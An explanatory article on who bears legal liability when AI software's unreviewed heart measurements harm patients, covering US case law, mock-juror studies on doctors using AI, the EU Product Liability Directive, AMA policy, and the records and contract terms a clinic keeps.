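Most US states apply the *learned intermediary doctrine* to prescription drugs and many medical devices. Under this rule, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor instead of the patient. The reasoning is that the doctor knows the patient, can weigh the risk and decides on the treatment.

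The rule fits only some warnings about unreviewed measurements. A doctor who has never seen the clip can still act on "Do not implant a device because of this measurement alone" by ordering another test. But a warning to "confirm that the outline follows the ventricle" is useless to a family doctor who has neither the clip nor the training.

Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which courts often consult, a maker must warn the patient directly if it has reason to know that health professionals won't be in a position to reduce the risk. A maker that sells software specifically for unreviewed use might therefore lose the protection it usually gets from warning health professionals when an error is one that only a person viewing the image could catch. No court seems to have tested this argument, and a warning would do little good if the patient couldn't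 act on it either.

### The nearest court cases

The closest decision is the Alabama Supreme Court's 2023 judgment in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Justia), which concerns a man whose heart ultrasound nobody interpreted. In 2015, Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic for heart tests after his father died of a congenital heart defect. An ultrasonographer measured his left ventricle, and the clinic sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas, whose software classed them as "normal". According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. Less than three weeks later, he died of an inherited heart muscle disease.

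One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before the death. The case therefore resembles one in which nobody reviews an AI measurement, but here a person made the measurements and the software applied fixed rules.

The trial court had ruled for all the defendants without a full trial. The Supreme Court revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors on procedural grounds. It ended the negligence claim against HeartWise but revived a fraud claim, because there was evidence that Sampson had reasonably relied on the company's statements about its programme. HeartWise had promised in its brochure to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis".

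Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that HeartWise avoided liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors, but omits the fraud claim. A maker that relies on cautious wording in its licence can still get into legal trouble over its advertising.

In the US, two patients have sued over TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery whose maker, Acclarent, added AI features in 2021. Both had strokes after injuries to a carotid artery, and one alleges that the system showed the surgeon's instruments in the wrong place. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة* reports that Acclarent denies the claims and that its owner says no evidence links the AI to the injuries. In September 2026 a Texas appeals court rejected Acclarent's petition in a dispute over blacked-out passages in its documents, but didn't decide whether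 the system had caused harm.

Lawsuits can come years after a new imaging technology, so the lack of decided cases doesn't show that unreviewed measurements are safe. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, the first lawsuits over ultrasound in one Illinois county came more than 10 years after the technology arrived, and the first over MRI came after four years. Patients may also never learn that a measurement was wrong, and many claims settle before a judgment.

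### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

To study how jurors might react, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to judge a hypothetical radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. The figures come from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a summary by AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI.

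| What mock jurors read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | Not given in the summary |

If participants were split evenly, each group had about 130 people, so the 23-point difference for the brain bleed is uncertain by about 11 points either way. When the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often its negative results were wrong also helped the radiologist, reducing support for the patient from half to a third, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

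*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a second experiment with 282 participants, tested whether the radiologist's effort affected judgments of fault. In the scenario, the radiologist wrongly dismissed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of participants faulted a radiologist who had looked at the scan once, after the AI's alarm, and 53% faulted one who had looked twice. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that each practice would have to weigh the legal benefit of a second look against the extra reading time.

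An earlier experiment on chemotherapy doses is closer to the invented case, in which the implanting cardiologist followed the software instead of overruling it. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* reports that mock jurors judged a doctor more favourably for accepting the AI's advice, even when that advice harmed the patient. The effect was strongest when the AI had recommended standard care.

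That result would help the cardiologist, but evidence about error rates might not. In Bernstein's experiments, a high rate of false alarms gave the radiologist a reason to doubt the AI. If the defibrillator patient's lawyer showed that the software often put patients near the 35% cutoff on the wrong side of it, jurors might ask why the cardiologist hadn't doubted the measurement.

None of these experiments included a doctor who had never seen the image. The benefit of a second look suggests that jurors care about effort, so they might be harsh on a doctor who could have opened the clip but didn't, and might excuse one who had no access to it. The participants judged short written cases, whereas real jurors hear experts and discuss the evidence with each other.

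The findings still raise a problem for human review, because a reviewer who fears being sued for overruling a correct number also has a reason to approve a wrong one. This would add to automation bias. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) also describes the concern that doctors will order unnecessary tests to protect themselves.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

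The defibrillator patient would have an easier claim against the maker under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It counts software as a product and doesn't require the patient to prove that anyone was careless. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs products that reached the market before then, even if the injury happens later.

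A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the label and instructions, and any use the maker could reasonably have foreseen. A maker that knows clinics send its product's measurements straight to family doctors can't rely on the label alone. Regulatory approval doesn't rule out a defect, as Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains.

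The patient would still have to prove the defect, his injury and the link between them, but the directive helps him in several ways:

1. If he presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results and records of similar faults.
2. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the software was defective. It makes the same presumption if the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury.
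3. Once he has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of that defect.
4. If technical complexity still makes the proof excessively difficult, he needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions. A court might accept a stray outline as an obvious malfunction, but probably not an ordinary error of a few points. From August 2028, a maker that breached the AI Act's human oversight requirements could also face the presumption about mandatory safety rules.

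The maker can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the clinic or the cardiologist for not looking at the clip. It also can't escape liability by showing that the fault appeared after the sale, if a software update under its control caused the fault. In many countries it can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

The directive leaves negligence claims against doctors and clinics to national law. A hospital could count as a manufacturer, though, if it substantially modifies a program and then puts it into service commercially. The definition also includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so hospitals that build their own measurement software should get legal advice.

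Many countries will probably miss the deadline for adopting the directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had done so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and 12 with draft laws. Germany published its law on 27 October. A Swedish parliamentary committee has backed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland had not published a draft as of 4 December, according to Matheson. Until a country has its own law, a patient there generally can't use the directive directly against a private company.

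National rules will also differ. Reed Smith notes that Germany will allow the defence about undiscoverable defects but Finland won't. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can order people and organisations outside the lawsuit to disclose evidence. A hospital could therefore have to produce its records even if the patient sues only the maker.

Italy has gone further by giving people harmed by an AI system a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against liability insurers, both in force since 30 September, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. The European Commission has withdrawn its proposal for a separate AI liability directive. Members of the European Parliament disagree about bringing such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

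In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and a final report should follow in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). For now, the defibrillator patient's clearest claim there would be for negligence.

### Should makers of autonomous tools accept liability?

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, wants makers to take more of the liability. On 9 November 2026, it adopted a policy that the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA also wants laws to protect doctors who decline to follow AI. According to Bettelheim, it wants AI companies to carry insurance, and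 hospitals to share responsibility for harm from products they require doctors to use.

Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company that developed the eye-disease program IDx-DR, has argued that makers of autonomous diagnostic AI should accept liability for its errors when customers use it as labelled.

The argument is persuasive for unreviewed measurements because the maker can examine errors from every customer, improve the software and spread the cost of claims across all its sales. A family doctor who receives one number can do none of this. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the AMA's October framework would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. In the defibrillator case, that test would put most of the responsibility on the maker and the clinic, and some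 on the cardiologist, who could have repeated the scan.

Makers can object that they don't control who holds the probe, how good the view is or where the clinic sends the number. If they had to pay for every error, they might raise prices or refuse to sell to small clinics, some of which have no specialist to measure the heart by hand. Doctors who were completely protected from liability would also have less reason to question a number that doesn't fit the patient.

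A rule limited to autonomous tools would also be easy to avoid. A maker could describe its software as an aid to a specialist while knowing that many customers use it without one. The rule would need to depend on both the label and how the maker expects customers to use the software.

The AMA has an interest in the outcome because it represents the doctors who would otherwise pay. In June, it adopted policies stating that AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously.

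### What to record and put in the contract

If the defibrillator patient sued, the clinic would have to reconstruct what happened to one measurement, possibly years earlier. Without records from the time, no one could establish several of the facts that would decide the case.

| Record (invented heart clinic) | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| The clip, the outline, the software version and its settings | Whether the error was visible and what caused it |
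| Who received the number, whether the clip came with it, and who opened the clip | Whether each doctor could have checked the measurement |
| The label and instructions in force that day | Whether the label covered this use |
| The maker's warnings, staff complaints and the clinic's response to each | Whether anyone ignored a known fault |
| Local test results and the reasons for the level of review | Whether the clinic chose the workflow carefully |

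The clinic should keep these records much longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs. Under the Product Liability Directive, a patient generally has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is liable. The outer limit is ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that emerge slowly. The patient's lawyer may obtain the same records, so a clinic that logs complaints also has to act on them.

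The contract determines how the clinic and the maker divide the cost. It should cover these points:

- **Agreed use.** The maker confirms in writing who may receive the number without the image, and how accurate the number is near the treatment threshold.
- **Compensation.** The maker pays for claims that result from faults in its software when the clinic uses it as agreed. The clinic should refuse any clause that makes it pay for the maker's faults. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the AMA's liability framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which shift such costs.
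- **Insurance.** The maker proves that it has enough cover for a serious injury and keeps it after the contract ends, because a promise to pay is worth little if the company fails.
- **Evidence.** The maker keeps old versions of the software and supplies its test results, fault reports and technical help if a patient sues.
- **Known faults.** The maker tells the clinic about serious faults within a fixed number of days, including faults found at other hospitals.

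The clinic should also check that any cap on the maker's payments exceeds the cost of a serious injury claim. In the EU, the contract can cap what the maker owes the clinic, but not what it owes the patient under the directive.
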